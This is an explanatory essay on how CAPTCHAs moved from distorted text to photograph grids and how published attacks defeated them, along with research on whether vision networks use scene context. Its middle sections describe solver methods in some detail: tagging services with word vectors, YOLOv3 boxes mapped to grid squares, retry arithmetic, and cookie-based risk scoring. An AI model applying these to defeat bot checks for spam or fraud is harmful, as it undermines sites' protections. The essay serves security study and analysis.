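# Vision transformers, large-scale pre-training and the end of still-image recognition as a test for telling humans from machines

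## From distorted text to photographs: the test and the belief behind it, 2003 to 2014

A CAPTCHA is an automatic test meant to be easy for people and hard for computer programs. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Websites use these tests to stop programs from opening thousands of email accounts, voting repeatedly in online polls or guessing passwords. In early versions, visitors had to type a distorted word. In December 2014 Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used CAPTCHA service, began requiring some visitors to pick out objects in photographs instead.

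Programs can now solve many of these photograph tests too. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) say two developments in machine vision ended the tests' usefulness. One is the vision transformer, a neural network that cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. The other is large-scale pre-training, in which a model trains on a very large general dataset before it is used for a particular task. They also say machines had struggled with photographs because they could not use the surrounding scene to work out what an object was. Using pictures of objects to tell humans from machines predates Google's photographs, as does the argument over what it means when a program passes.

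### The bargain of 2003

According to course notes from Rutgers University, the first such test dates to 1997, when Andrei Broder's team at the search engine AltaVista used distorted text to block programs that submitted web addresses in bulk. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), from Carnegie Mellon University and IBM, set out the theory in *CAPTCHA*, a paper for that year's Eurocrypt cryptography conference. They described a program that generates and grades tests which most humans can pass but current computer programs can't. One of their examples was a November 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science, in which students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000.

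Nobody can prove that a program will fail a test that people pass, because on a mechanistic view the human brain is itself a program that passes it. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore followed cryptographers, who build systems on the assumption that nobody can factor a 1024-bit number in reasonable time. A CAPTCHA rests on the assumption that nobody can solve a certain hard AI problem better than the field currently can, where "hard" means only that the people working on the problem agree that it is hard. Formally, a test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a share α of people pass it with probability above β, and if anyone could turn a program that passes with probability above η into a solution of the hard problem. Websites can therefore use the test to tell people from programs until somebody breaks it, which would also solve a useful AI problem.

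The test therefore needs a gap between β and η, and a site can widen any gap by repeating the test. If the best program passes with probability 0.10, requiring two passes in a row cuts this to 0.01. But the number of rounds needed grows, in general, with 1/(β − η)², so halving the gap quadruples the number of rounds, and people will not sit through many.

The definition also allows an attacker to know everything about the test except its random choices, and it bars the designer from relying on a hidden database. Google's later photograph tests, which used pictures from the company's own datasets, are hard to reconcile with that rule.

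The tests proposed in 2003 already included pictures of objects. One test, Animal-PIX, showed a distorted picture of a common animal and asked the visitor to choose its name from a list of twenty. Von Ahn and colleagues expected the distortion to cause most of the difficulty for machines. People later came to believe that photographs would be difficult for machines because of the scene itself.

### How distorted text fell

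Yahoo protected its free email accounts with EZ-Gimpy, which showed one distorted English word on a cluttered background. A harder version, Gimpy, showed ten words in overlapping pairs and asked for any three. The first break came in 2003, when Mori and Malik reported in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* a program that found the word in 176 of 191 EZ-Gimpy images (92%) and passed 33% of the time on 24 Gimpy images.

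The program contained no neural network. It sampled points along the edges in an image, described each point by a coarse histogram of where the other edge points lay around it, and compared these descriptions with stored ones for known shapes. A version that looked for letters and then assembled them into words solved 83% of the EZ-Gimpy images. The 92% came from a version that matched whole words at once. Mori and Malik tried this because even a person could hardly read single letters cut out of Gimpy images, though the whole word was clear. The program was already using context to identify ambiguous parts, but that context was only the rest of a word from a dictionary of a few hundred, which is much simpler than a street scene.

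The bargain of 2003 worked as intended, at least for the academics. *Up to the Challenge*, an article in SIAM News, quotes Manuel Blum as "impressed" and "grateful" that a general technique had solved Gimpy. Yahoo's Manber, a former professor, was also pleased, but with his "Yahoo hat on" he saw more work to do.

In 2004 Moy and colleagues reported further breaks in *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*, with 99% accuracy on EZ-Gimpy and 78% on a four-letter variant. *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (2005), a Microsoft paper, divided the reading of distorted text into segmentation (finding where each character is) and recognition (naming it). It found that computers were better than humans at recognizing single characters, so the protection had to come from segmentation.

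Google's own researchers removed that protection as well. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted to read house numbers for Google's maps. They used a convolutional network, a neural network that builds up an image from small local filters applied everywhere in it. Older systems located, separated and read the characters in separate steps. This one took in the pixels of the whole sequence and produced a probability for its length and for the character in each position:

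P(S | X) = P(L = n | X) × P(S₁ = s₁ | X) × … × P(Sₙ = sₙ | X)

Here X is the image, S the sequence and L its length. The network received no outside information about where one character ended and the next began. After training on millions of reCAPTCHA images, a network of this design transcribed 99.8% of 100,000 test images from the hardest category. Google publicised the result in April 2014, and Engadget's *Google's latest Street View algorithm beats its bot-sniffing security system* (2014) reported the company's assurance that it no longer judged visitors by the typed text alone.

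### Why photographs

That assurance had some basis. In October 2013 Google's *reCAPTCHA just got easier (but only if you’re human)* (2013) had announced a system that tracked how a visitor behaved before, during and after the test. The distorted letters now served "less as a test of humanity" and more as a way to draw out behaviour the system could score. It gave harder puzzles to suspected programs and easy ones to trusted visitors. Several readers asked in the comments why Google needed a puzzle at all if it could already tell who was human.

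*Are you a robot?* (Shet, 2014) introduced a new version of reCAPTCHA that let most people pass by ticking a checkbox. In the week before the announcement, more than 60% of WordPress's reCAPTCHA traffic and more than 80% of the games shop Humble Bundle's went through this simpler check. A puzzle appeared only when the scoring system could not confidently tell a person from a program. One of the new puzzles asked visitors to select all the pictures that matched a clue, such as cats or turkeys.

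Shet's stated reason for using pictures was that tapping photographs on a phone is much easier than typing distorted text. In the announcement, he called image labelling a classic computer vision problem but did not claim that machines could not solve it.

That claim appears in accounts written later. Ng Chong of the United Nations University, in Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?*, says the bet was that recognising objects in messy photographs "was still a uniquely human skill". Liu and colleagues also name the ability that machines lacked, "contextual grounding", which means using the surrounding scene to work out what an object is. For example, a red smudge is more likely to be a traffic light if it hangs over a junction than if it sits on a shelf. This is a sensible explanation of why such a test might work, but the 2014 announcement is poor evidence that the designers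 had it in mind.

### Nine pictures, or one picture in sixteen squares

An image grid challenge is a CAPTCHA that asks the user to select the pictures, or the squares of one picture, that show a named object. reCAPTCHA has used both forms, which Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) describe in detail in *Robot Visions*. The three-by-three grid holds nine separate pictures, and the user decides whether each one shows the object. Sometimes a new picture replaces each one the user selects, and the user continues until no matches remain. The four-by-four grid divides a single photograph into sixteen squares, and the user must select every square that contains part of the object, such as a motorcycle.

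Guessing almost never works in either format, because nine yes-or-no choices allow 512 different answers and sixteen allow 65,536. But the four-by-four grid also requires a program to locate the object. The program must know where a motorcycle begins and ends, not just that the photograph contains one, and a single square may show only part of a tyre, or road that could belong to any picture.

Sivakorn and Gottlieb measured how much this matters on 338 four-by-four challenges. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, scored the squares one at a time and got 12.7% of the challenges entirely right. OWLv2, a model that processes the whole photograph and draws boxes around the objects it finds, got 43.5%. The comparison shows that judging squares in isolation is a bad way to solve this grid. It doesn't measure the value of context alone, because the two models differ in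 many other ways and OWLv2 is built specifically to locate objects.

### The claim in three parts

Liu and colleagues write that vision transformers and large-scale pre-training have "bridged this gap" between machines and people. The claim appears in the background section of a paper that mainly proposes new, interactive challenges. In their view, modern backbones, the main networks that turn an image into features for other components to use, can interpret complex scenes with precision. They conclude that static visual perception, which means recognising and locating things in a single still image with no motion or interaction, no longer works as a reliable security barrier.

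This runs together three statements:

1. Machines now match people at recognising and locating objects in still images.
2. Vision transformers and large-scale pre-training are the reason.
3. Context was what machines had lacked.

Any of these claims could be false while the others were true. If convolutional networks could already solve the image grids, machines might well match people today, but the vision transformer would explain less of the improvement. If the new models recognise a bus by its paint and outline and make little use of the street around it, then they closed the gap without learning to use context, the ability machines supposedly lacked. A model could also use context very well and still be worse than a person at marking the edge of a bicycle.

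There is already some reason to consider the statements separately. Liu and colleagues cite three attacks on reCAPTCHA, from 2016, 2020 and 2024, as evidence of what modern backbones can do. The first two predate the 2021 conference paper they cite for the vision transformer. The third, *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* by Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), used YOLO, a family of object-detection models, and its success does not by itself show that transformers were necessary. The account of distorted text has a similar flaw. It credits convolutional networks, which is fair for Google's 99.8%, but it also cites Mori and Malik, who broke Yahoo's test without one.

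### What a pass measures

The security conclusion can also be right when the first of the three statements is wrong, because a program does not need to match people to get past a CAPTCHA. Two measures help separate these questions. Per-challenge accuracy is the share of challenges answered correctly. In the strict form that Sivakorn and Gottlieb use, one missed or extra square makes the whole answer wrong. Session success rate is the share of visits that end in a pass, however many challenges were needed.

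Retries can drive the two far apart. Suppose a program solves any one challenge with probability p, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that it fails k times running is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With five tries, OWLv2's 43.5% success rate on the four-by-four grid would rise to 1 − 0.565⁵, or about 94%, and Mori and Malik's 33% on Gimpy would rise to about 86%. They judged 33% enough to make Gimpy useless, since a computer can flood a site with thousands of requests.

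Sivakorn and Gottlieb present the 94% as the result of a simplified model, which rests on strong assumptions. Tries are not independent if a program is bad at crosswalks and the site keeps showing crosswalks. One success may also not be enough. If the site demanded five correct answers in a row, the same program would get through 0.435⁵ of the time, or under 2%. Von Ahn and colleagues had this kind of repetition in mind, but it would also block many people, since a person who is right nine times out of ten would pass only 59% of the time. A session success rate above 90% is a problem for a website, but it is weak evidence that the program sees as well as a person does.

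reCAPTCHA poses a further difficulty because it does not grade the picture answers alone. The Rutgers University notes list cookies, network address, mouse movement and the timing of clicks among what it scores. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a large user study of the service, describes the image challenge as a fallback for visitors whose cookies are not convincing enough. Plesner and colleagues likewise found evidence that the service relies heavily on cookies and browser history. A program with a convincing browsing history might therefore pass with mediocre answers or never be shown a photograph, while one with no history might face repeated challenges despite answering well.

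Researchers can reduce this problem. Sivakorn and Gottlieb ran their live sessions in fresh browsers with no Google account, so that no earlier history could help the program. They also tested their models on saved challenges, where the risk score has no effect and the only standard is a human annotator's answers. That comes closest to measuring image recognition, although the annotator must still decide whether a sliver of wheel in the corner of a square counts as a motorcycle.

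## Image challenges solved before vision transformers were in use, 2008 to 2020

Programs could pass a photograph test well before Google introduced one. In 2007 Elson and colleagues proposed Asirra, a CAPTCHA in which visitors had to tell cats from dogs in twelve pictures. The designers presumed that this task, which people do very well, was hard for computers. Within a year, *Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA* (Golle, 2008) described a program that labelled 82.7% of the pictures correctly.

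The program used support-vector machines rather than a neural network. It measured the colours and textures in a picture and passed the measurements to these machines, which learn from labelled examples where to draw the boundary between two classes.

An accuracy of 82.7% sounds close to a solution, but the visitor had to get all twelve pictures right. If mistakes on different pictures are independent, the chance of that is

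0.827¹² ≈ 0.102

Golle gives 10.3%, and the difference is due to rounding. The designers had estimated a 0.2% chance of a successful machine attack, which corresponds to about 60% accuracy per picture. Raising that accuracy from 60% to 83% therefore made a pass about fifty times as likely. By the same arithmetic, a program needs 94.4% accuracy per picture to pass half the time and 99.1% to pass nine times out of ten.

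Despite a 10% pass rate, Golle thought Asirra could still be both secure and pleasant to use with safeguards. Golle advised websites to limit attempts and to drop a scheme that gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, since it weakened the test considerably.

### How a convolutional network finds an object

The attacks on Google's photographs relied on convolutional networks, which pass small filters, often three pixels square, over every part of an image. Each filter is a grid of numbers that produces a high value where the pixels match a certain pattern, such as dark pixels beside light ones. The next layer applies its own filters to those values and so detects combinations of edges, such as corners and curves. Values in each further layer depend on a larger part of the image, until some filters respond to a wheel or a row of windows. The final layer converts the values into a score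 for each label, such as "bus" or "boat". During training, a program compares the scores with the correct labels on many thousands of pictures and adjusts the filters to reduce the error. A network of this kind labels the whole image, while an object detector also predicts where each object is. For many positions in the image, the detector calculates four numbers that define a rectangle, called a bounding box, together with a label and a confidence score. It keeps the boxes with high enough confidence.

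### Tags and word vectors against the first picture test

*I Am Robot* (Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis, 2016) reported an attack on the picture test that Google had launched at the end of 2014. (Sivakorn also co-wrote the 2026 study *Robot Visions*.) The early version of the test showed a sample picture and nine candidates, usually with a word such as "wine", and asked users to pick the candidates that resembled the sample. The subjects were mostly food and animals, and ten subjects accounted for more than 90% of the challenges.

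The program sent the pictures to an image-tagging service, which returns words describing what a picture contains. For a picture of a glass of red wine, the commercial service Clarifai returned twenty tags that ranged from "drink" to "cabernet". If a tag matched the clue, the program selected the picture. If a tag matched the clue from another challenge, such as "sushi", it rejected the picture.

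Many pictures fell into neither group, because the services often described the right object in the wrong words. For these the researchers used word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They trained the vectors on pairs of tags and clues, so that a tag that often accompanied a clue ended up with a similar list. The program then measured how similar a tag *a* was to a clue *b* by the angle between their vectors:

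similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when two vectors point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. A picture tagged "merlot" could now count towards "wine" even if "wine" was not among its tags.

Choosing the pictures that shared the most Clarifai tags with the sample picture passed 38.9% of 700 saved challenges. The pass rate rose to 58% after adding the clue and the results of a reverse image search, to 61.2% after adding sharper copies of the same pictures from the web, and to 66.6% after adding the word vectors. Against the live service, the full system passed 70.78% of 2,235 challenges, taking about 19 seconds on each.

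That last figure overstates how well the system recognised pictures, because Google graded leniently at the time. It accepted an answer that added one wrong picture to the right ones, and when there were more than two right pictures, it accepted an answer that missed one. About three quarters of the challenges had exactly two right pictures, so the program always chose three. Picking three of the nine pictures at random would pass one in twelve of the challenges with two right pictures. When Sivakorn and colleagues required exactly the right set on their saved challenges, the best service solved 40.2% of them.

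The program also benefited from reCAPTCHA's reuse of pictures. The researchers had labelled 3,000 of them by hand, and in the live test the program found 1,515 sample pictures and 385 candidates in this collection and looked up their labels.

The team also tested a version that used no online service. It combined Caffe, a freely available package for running convolutional networks, with the word vectors and the hand-labelled collection, and passed 41.57% of the challenges. On a similar test from Facebook, which showed twelve candidate images, the system using Clarifai passed 83.5% of 200 challenges. Sivakorn and colleagues say the score was higher because Facebook's pictures were sharper and its challenges tended to mix unrelated subjects. In Google's challenges, the wrong images usually belonged to the same category as the right ones, so a program had to tell, for example, one dish from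 another.

For comparison, the researchers sent the 700 saved challenges to a company that pays people to solve CAPTCHAs. The workers got 258 exactly right and would have passed 321 (about 46%) under Google's lenient rules. But 88 challenges expired before anyone answered, and the pictures were so small that people could not always make them out. The results therefore reflect the conditions of hurried piecework more than people's ability to recognise images.

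By then Sivakorn and colleagues were writing that "extracting semantic information from images is no longer an obstacle for machines", though one of their own experiments should have made them more careful. When they drew a grid of lines over the pictures in 100 challenges, the pass rate dropped to 16% with Clarifai and 13% with Caffe. For one of these pictures, Clarifai returned tags such as "window" and "office building", while Caffe suggested a prison. Only pictures of animals were still recognised, because the services identified the lines as a cage. The team did not test people on the altered pictures, but most people could probably still recognise a plate of pasta with a few lines across it.

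### Google changes the test, then the pictures

After the researchers disclosed the attack, Google removed the sample picture and the lenient grading. The photographs seem to have changed later. In 2018 they were still fairly simple and covered only ten kinds of object, and Weng and colleagues passed 79% of the challenges with a convolutional network that classified the pictures. In a talk that May, *In Deep Trouble*, Polakis (2018) called it "unrealistic" to tell people from bots with straightforward tasks. The following year, *Can Today's Machine Learning Pass* tested ready-made services on 10,500 image CAPTCHAs and concluded that the services could pass such tests.

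The test then became much harder for these services. For *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021), Hossen, Tu and colleagues collected 10,385 reCAPTCHA challenges between May and November 2019. Street objects had replaced food, and buses, traffic lights, crosswalks, cars and fire hydrants made up over 75% of the challenges. Earlier pictures had usually shown one object against a plain background, whereas the new ones showed ordinary scenes with several objects.

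Google had also begun to degrade some pictures with blur and noise. Hossen and colleagues suspected that a few were adversarial examples, which are images with small, calculated changes that cause a network to mislabel them. The 2016 paper had recommended using such images as a defence, but nobody outside Google could confirm that the company had done so. Heavy degradation was rare, appearing in 52 of the 1,048 images that the researchers' program tried to solve.

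They submitted 100 live challenges through each of four commercial tagging services. Amazon's passed 47%, Microsoft's 34%, Clarifai's 27% and Google's own 19%. Clarifai had been the best service in the 2016 attack, but the two results are not directly comparable, because the earlier system also used reverse image search and a store of old pictures, and it benefited from lenient grading. Still, Google had clearly made its challenges considerably harder for machines again by changing what the photographs showed, and the verdicts of 2016 and 2018 look premature.

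The failures seemed to have two causes. A square containing part of a crosswalk often contained a car and a traffic light as well, and the service would name everything except the crosswalk. A large object might also extend over several squares, some of which held only a sliver of it. Even a convolutional classifier that the researchers trained on the right objects, using over 98,000 images of 18 kinds of object, passed only 21% of the challenges.

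### What a box supplies

An object detector avoids much of the trouble because it processes the photograph before it is divided into squares. For example, a picture 400 pixels wide and 400 high might be divided into sixteen squares, each 100 pixels on a side, numbered from left to right starting at the top. If the detector draws a box around a bus from 120 to 280 pixels across and 130 to 270 pixels down, the box covers parts of the second and third columns and the second and third rows. The answer is therefore squares 6, 7, 10 and 11.

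Even if a square shows only a bumper and some asphalt, the detector has already found the whole vehicle and only has to calculate which squares the vehicle's bounding box overlaps.

The box does not have to be exact either. Its left edge could lie almost anywhere between 100 and 200 pixels without changing the answer. But at 95 pixels, the program would add squares 5 and 9, and a strict grader would reject the answer. Because the box is a rectangle, it can also touch a square that contains no part of an oddly shaped object.

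Hossen and colleagues trained two versions of YOLOv3, an object detector built on a convolutional network. They trained the first on MS COCO, a public dataset of everyday scenes, and the second on 6,900 pictures they had labelled themselves, including 2,100 from reCAPTCHA. The second set covered objects missing from MS COCO, such as crosswalks and stairs. Together, the two detectors passed 656 of 788 live challenges (83.25%), taking about 20 seconds per challenge.

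The box alone does not explain the success, because the commercial detection services that the researchers also tried did badly. The table shows the share of live challenges that each approach passed.

| Approach | General-purpose commercial services | Networks that Hossen and colleagues trained for reCAPTCHA's objects |
|---|---|---|
| Naming what each square contains | 19% to 47% | 21% |
| Drawing boxes on the whole picture | 31% to 38% | 83.25% |

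Amazon's detection service scored 38%, lower than its tagging service. In most of the failures the researchers examined, the commercial detectors had missed at least one bus, car or other common object. Only the network that both drew boxes and was trained on the right objects reached 83%. The comparison is rough, since every figure except the 83.25% comes from only 100 challenges and the networks differed in other ways too. But the gap is too large to be due to chance.

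The detectors were far from perfect. Researchers usually score a detector by its mean average precision, which combines how many of the objects it finds with how many of its boxes are right. Here a box counted as right if it shared with the hand-drawn box at least half of the total area the two covered. The first detector scored 57.4% and the second 51.8%. The team had chosen YOLOv3 for its speed and accepted that other detectors might be slightly more accurate. A program could evidently pass most of Google's challenges without the "precision" that Liu and colleagues attribute to modern networks, partly because choosing the right squares requires only a rough idea of where an object is.

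Degrading the pictures, Google's defence, made them harder for the detectors, but training on similar pictures reduced the difficulty. The 52 worst pictures contained 203 target objects, of which the original detectors found 114, or 56%. After further training on artificially blurred and noisy pictures, they found 149. After training that also included 500 degraded reCAPTCHA pictures, they found 167, or 82%.

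Google's grading had not become lenient again. Hossen and colleagues deliberately submitted answers with mistakes in challenges where each selected picture is replaced by a new one, and none of the combinations they tried passed more than 6% of the time. reCAPTCHA sometimes set several puzzles in a row, and the researchers counted each series as one challenge, so their 83.25% is not strictly a per-puzzle accuracy. About 81% of the passes involved a single puzzle.

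Five paid human solving services, again used for comparison, each attempted 500 challenges and passed between 67.2% and 98.2% of them. Three were more accurate than the detector, but even the quickest took more than three times as long. By 2020, a program was about as useful to a spammer as hired labour, though careful people were still more accurate.

### The wrong evidence for vision transformers

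Neither attack used a vision transformer, although Liu and colleagues cite both as evidence of what modern backbones can do. One of the tools in the 2016 attack, Google's reverse image search, built on a convolutional network (CNN) from 2012, and Sivakorn and Gottlieb describe the whole attack as "CNN-based". Hossen and colleagues used YOLOv3, whose backbone, Darknet-53, is named for its 53 convolutional layers. They had a first version working by August 2019, when they reported it to Google, and it still worked in March 2020.

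Convolutional networks could pass most image grid challenges before vision transformers were in use, so vision transformers cannot have been the first to make those challenges unsafe. The two citations therefore support the conclusion about security but count against the proposed cause. The claim about modern backbones can still be defended on its own, because a backbone need not be a transformer.

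In 2016 the researchers took image networks that other people had trained for general purposes and added only a way of matching words, so their success owed something to pre-training, though on a much smaller scale than later models would use. General-purpose services failed on the street scenes of 2019, and the team that succeeded had to train detectors for a short list of objects. This took little effort because Google's test used only 19 kinds of object. If Google had added another kind, such as wheelbarrows, the researchers would have needed labelled pictures of it.

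A narrower claim may still hold, that the newer models removed the need for such preparation. Plesner and colleagues in 2024 still trained a classifier on a fixed list of objects, whereas Sivakorn and Gottlieb in 2026 used models that accept any word. That difference could come from the transformer or from the amount of training data, because a convolutional network can also learn from a very large dataset.

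The attacks provide even less evidence about the role of context. YOLOv3 processes the whole photograph, so the road and the kerb can contribute to its score for a bus, but Hossen and colleagues did not test whether it could still detect the bus with the street blanked out.

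## Did the networks use scene context as people do? Experiments of 2018 to 2021

Around the time Hossen and colleagues were training YOLOv3 to find buses in Google's challenges, other researchers were testing how much such networks relied on an object's surroundings. They moved objects into the wrong scenes or removed the scene, and counted the errors.

These experiments found two effects of scene context that are easy to confuse. A network uses context if a fitting scene makes it more accurate than it is with the object alone, and it is misled by context if an unfitting scene makes it less accurate than that. A network can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other, and people show both effects.

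### How a scene helps people, and how it misleads them

Irving Biederman, Robert Mezzanotte and Jan Rabinowitz published the classic experiments in 1982. They flashed drawings of scenes in which an object broke a usual relation with its surroundings, for example by floating without support, being the wrong size or appearing where it did not belong. People missed such objects more often than objects in ordinary positions.

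In a 2007 review, Aude Oliva and Antonio Torralba explained that a scene can quickly help people recognise objects because they grasp its gist, or coarse overall layout, at a glance, before they have named anything in it. Streets and kitchens have typical layouts, so people can use the gist to predict which objects are likely to be there and roughly where. Cars, for example, will be on the ground. *Context in object detection* (2025) cites the review as part of growing evidence that people do not recognise objects in isolation.

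Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much weight the scene deserves. For two candidate objects A and B,

odds of A over B = (how much better A fits the object's appearance) × (how much more common A is in such a scene)

Suppose there is a small white oval on a desk. A blurred picture of it fits a bar of soap twice as well as a computer mouse, but mice are twenty times as common as soap on desks, so the odds favour the mouse by ten to one. If a sharp picture fits soap a thousand times better than a mouse, the odds favour soap by fifty to one, even on a desk. The scene should therefore matter most when an object is small or blurred. Even someone who weighs the evidence perfectly will make mistakes when an object is somewhere unusual.

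Scene context helped people most with small objects in *Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2019), which used 2,259 images with 55 kinds of object. Online workers saw a box marking an object's position, then the image for a fifth of a second, and typed one word for the object. When the image showed only the rectangle around the object, they correctly named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Adding the full scene multiplied their accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects but only by 1.1 for the largest.

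The rough layout was enough, as the gist account predicts. People did just as well when the surroundings were moderately blurred, or when the researchers cut the image into four pieces and shuffled those without the object. Shuffling sixteen pieces lowered their accuracy. It helped people to see the surroundings for even 25 milliseconds before the object appeared by itself. A meaningless texture with similar low-level statistics did not help.

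When Zhang and colleagues pasted objects into photographs taken from a different category, people recognized the objects less accurately than when they saw the rectangle alone. So the wrong context can mislead people too, at least in a brief glimpse.

### Signals from outside the object

Networks were also sensitive to what lay outside an object. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various places in a picture of a living room. One of the strongest detectors then available missed the elephant in many positions and labelled it a chair in one. The elephant also made the detector miss a cup and a book elsewhere in the room and label a chair as a couch.

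The measured effects were less dramatic than the elephant example. On 29 images, under a fairly loose criterion, the pasted object disturbed the detection of other objects at 20.6% of the positions tried. The figure was 4.5% when the researchers counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the others, so much of the disturbance came from covering them. Similar errors appeared when the researchers copied an object to another place in its own photograph, which creates no strange combination of objects. Pasting also leaves sharp edges that ordinary photographs lack.

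One small test used a picture of a partly hidden cat that YOLOv3 had labelled as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the bounding box did not change the label. Blanking everything inside the box except the cat corrected it, but adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". This shows that pixels outside the box could affect the label, but not that the detector used scene context. The paper was a demonstration on a few dozen pictures and gives no standard score for ranking later detectors.

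In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues ran a larger and better controlled test. They took photographs from ImageNet, the labelled collection then used to train most image networks, and sorted them into nine broad classes such as dog, vehicle and insect. When they trained networks on backgrounds alone, with the objects removed, most of these networks named the missing object's class 40% to 50% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing.

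Xiao and colleagues then pasted objects onto new backgrounds. Because pasting might itself cause errors, they compared two pasted versions of each picture, one with a background from the same class and one with a background from a random class. A ResNet-50 convolutional network pre-trained on all of ImageNet scored 82.3% with matching backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. The same design trained only on the nine classes fell from 89.9% to 75.6%. They could not explain why the pre-trained network depended less on backgrounds. Training on more pictures or on finer classes made little difference.

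In their abstract, the researchers report a more alarming figure, that networks misclassify images "up to 87.5% of the time" with adversarially chosen backgrounds. This is a worst case, meaning that for 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network name the background's class instead. Random backgrounds caused far fewer errors.

The most useful result came from a network they trained on pictures with randomly swapped backgrounds. On such pictures it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than a network trained on the originals, but it was less accurate on the originals themselves. Given only backgrounds, it did barely better than chance. It was hard to mislead because it had largely stopped using context, whereas people can use context without being easily misled by it.

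By contrast, networks with higher ImageNet scores extracted more information from backgrounds alone but lost less accuracy when the background was wrong. The abstract mentions only the second trend, saying that more accurate models "tend to depend on backgrounds less".

Scene context still misleads newer networks. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including vision transformers and CLIP, on a new set of pasted pictures. They removed the original object from each of 1,137 backgrounds, filled the hole and inserted objects related to the original to varying degrees. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant pairings, and every model declined. These figures are not comparable with those of Xiao and colleagues, because these models chose among a thousand classes instead of nine. The result also depends on how relatedness is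 measured. Bersch and colleagues based their measure on how image classifiers arrange their classes, and a measure based on a dictionary's hierarchy of words gave a different curve.

Mismatched backgrounds impaired recognition mainly when they were natural scenes. On a minority of backgrounds, more often rooms or other human surroundings, models recognised objects better the less they belonged there. This may be because it is easier to predict which objects will appear in a forest than in a living room.

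### Unfamiliar places, rooms and angles

Pasted pictures isolate the effect of the background but look artificial. Two other tests used real photographs, which makes it harder to tell how many of the errors were due to context.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by animals. Every picture from one camera has nearly the same background. The researchers trained a convolutional network on pictures from ten places in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken at those places on other days and at nine new places. It mislabelled 19.1% of the animals at the familiar places and 41.0% at the new ones.

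Cropping the pictures to the animals reduced these errors to 8.1% and 19.6%. The gap between familiar and new places shrank from about 22 points to about 11, but the error rate was still more than twice as high in new places. Some background remained inside the crops, and the lighting and the camera could differ from place to place. The surroundings explain part of the failure, but this experiment can't show that they explain most of it.

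The ability to find an animal transferred to new places better than the ability to name it. The detectors' average precision fell only from about 77% at familiar places to 71% at new ones, and the difference almost vanished when the researchers pooled the frames of a sequence. Beery and colleagues nevertheless called current systems "glorified pattern-matching machines". In one of their examples, the tagging service Clarifai identified a cow in a pasture with near certainty, but its top tags for cows on a beach included "water" and "beach" and left out the cow.

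Later work avoided much of this problem by separating the detection of animals from the identification of species. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, proposed using a general animal detector everywhere and training a classifier for each new region on a smaller set of labelled pictures. *Elephants and Algorithms* (2023) says that one such detector, MegaDetector, transfers easily to new environments. Identifying species across regions remains a research problem, and *WildIng* (2026) still uses the 2018 pictures, along with others from the Serengeti, to study it.

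The other test, ObjectNet, varied the object's orientation and the camera angle as well as the place. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked nearly 6,000 online workers to photograph household objects at home. An app specified one of four rooms, how to turn the object and one of three camera angles. A chair might be lying on its back in a bathroom. After checking the photographs, the researchers kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of object, of which 113 also appear in ImageNet.

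On those 113 kinds, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own pictures. One of them, ResNet-152, got 29% right. Training its last layer on eight ObjectNet pictures of each kind raised this to 39%, and training it on 64 of each raised it to only 50%. In a preliminary check, seven people scored around 95% on a slightly different task, saying which objects were present in a scene.

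The unusual rooms seem to have caused only a small part of the lost performance. Barbu and colleagues found a gap of about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, compared with 20 for rotation and 15 for camera angle. The gap between rooms probably overstates their effect, because the rooms were ranked separately for each kind of object before averaging, and with only about 40 pictures per room, chance alone would put some well ahead of others. Borji (2021) cropped the pictures to the object, which removes most of the room, and recovered only around 10% to 15% of the lost performance, so most of the loss must have had other causes, such as objects being shown from unusual angles, like a teapot seen from below.

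Scores on ObjectNet have since risen. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists five pre-trained image encoders that score between 73.0% and 82.2% without training on labelled examples of the task. These scores may not cover all 313 kinds of object, because the standard version of the test uses a reduced set, as *Perception Encoder* (2025) notes, but the improvement is still very large. When ObjectNet appeared, Boris Katz, one of its creators, said in MIT CSAIL's *Object-recognition dataset stumps the world’s best vision models* that feeding detectors huge amounts of data brought "diminishing returns". That judgement looks premature, because the later encoders had trained on far larger collections, though they also had newer architectures.

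### People and networks on the same pictures

Zhang and colleagues gave their pictures to people as well as to several networks, so their study, unlike these machine tests, measured how much people gain or lose from the same changes of scene. They also built their own network, CATNet, which applies a convolutional network to the object's rectangle and to the whole image, then computes over several steps how much weight to give each part of the image. They trained it only on ordinary scenes.

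CATNet's accuracy rose and fell across the conditions much as people's did, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.95 in the seven experiments on the amount and content of context. In the experiment that varied object size, people averaged 58% and CATNet 48%. In the one with swapped scenes, people scored 43% and CATNet 44%. But when objects were smallest, the full scene multiplied CATNet's accuracy by 2.5, compared with 4.7 for people.

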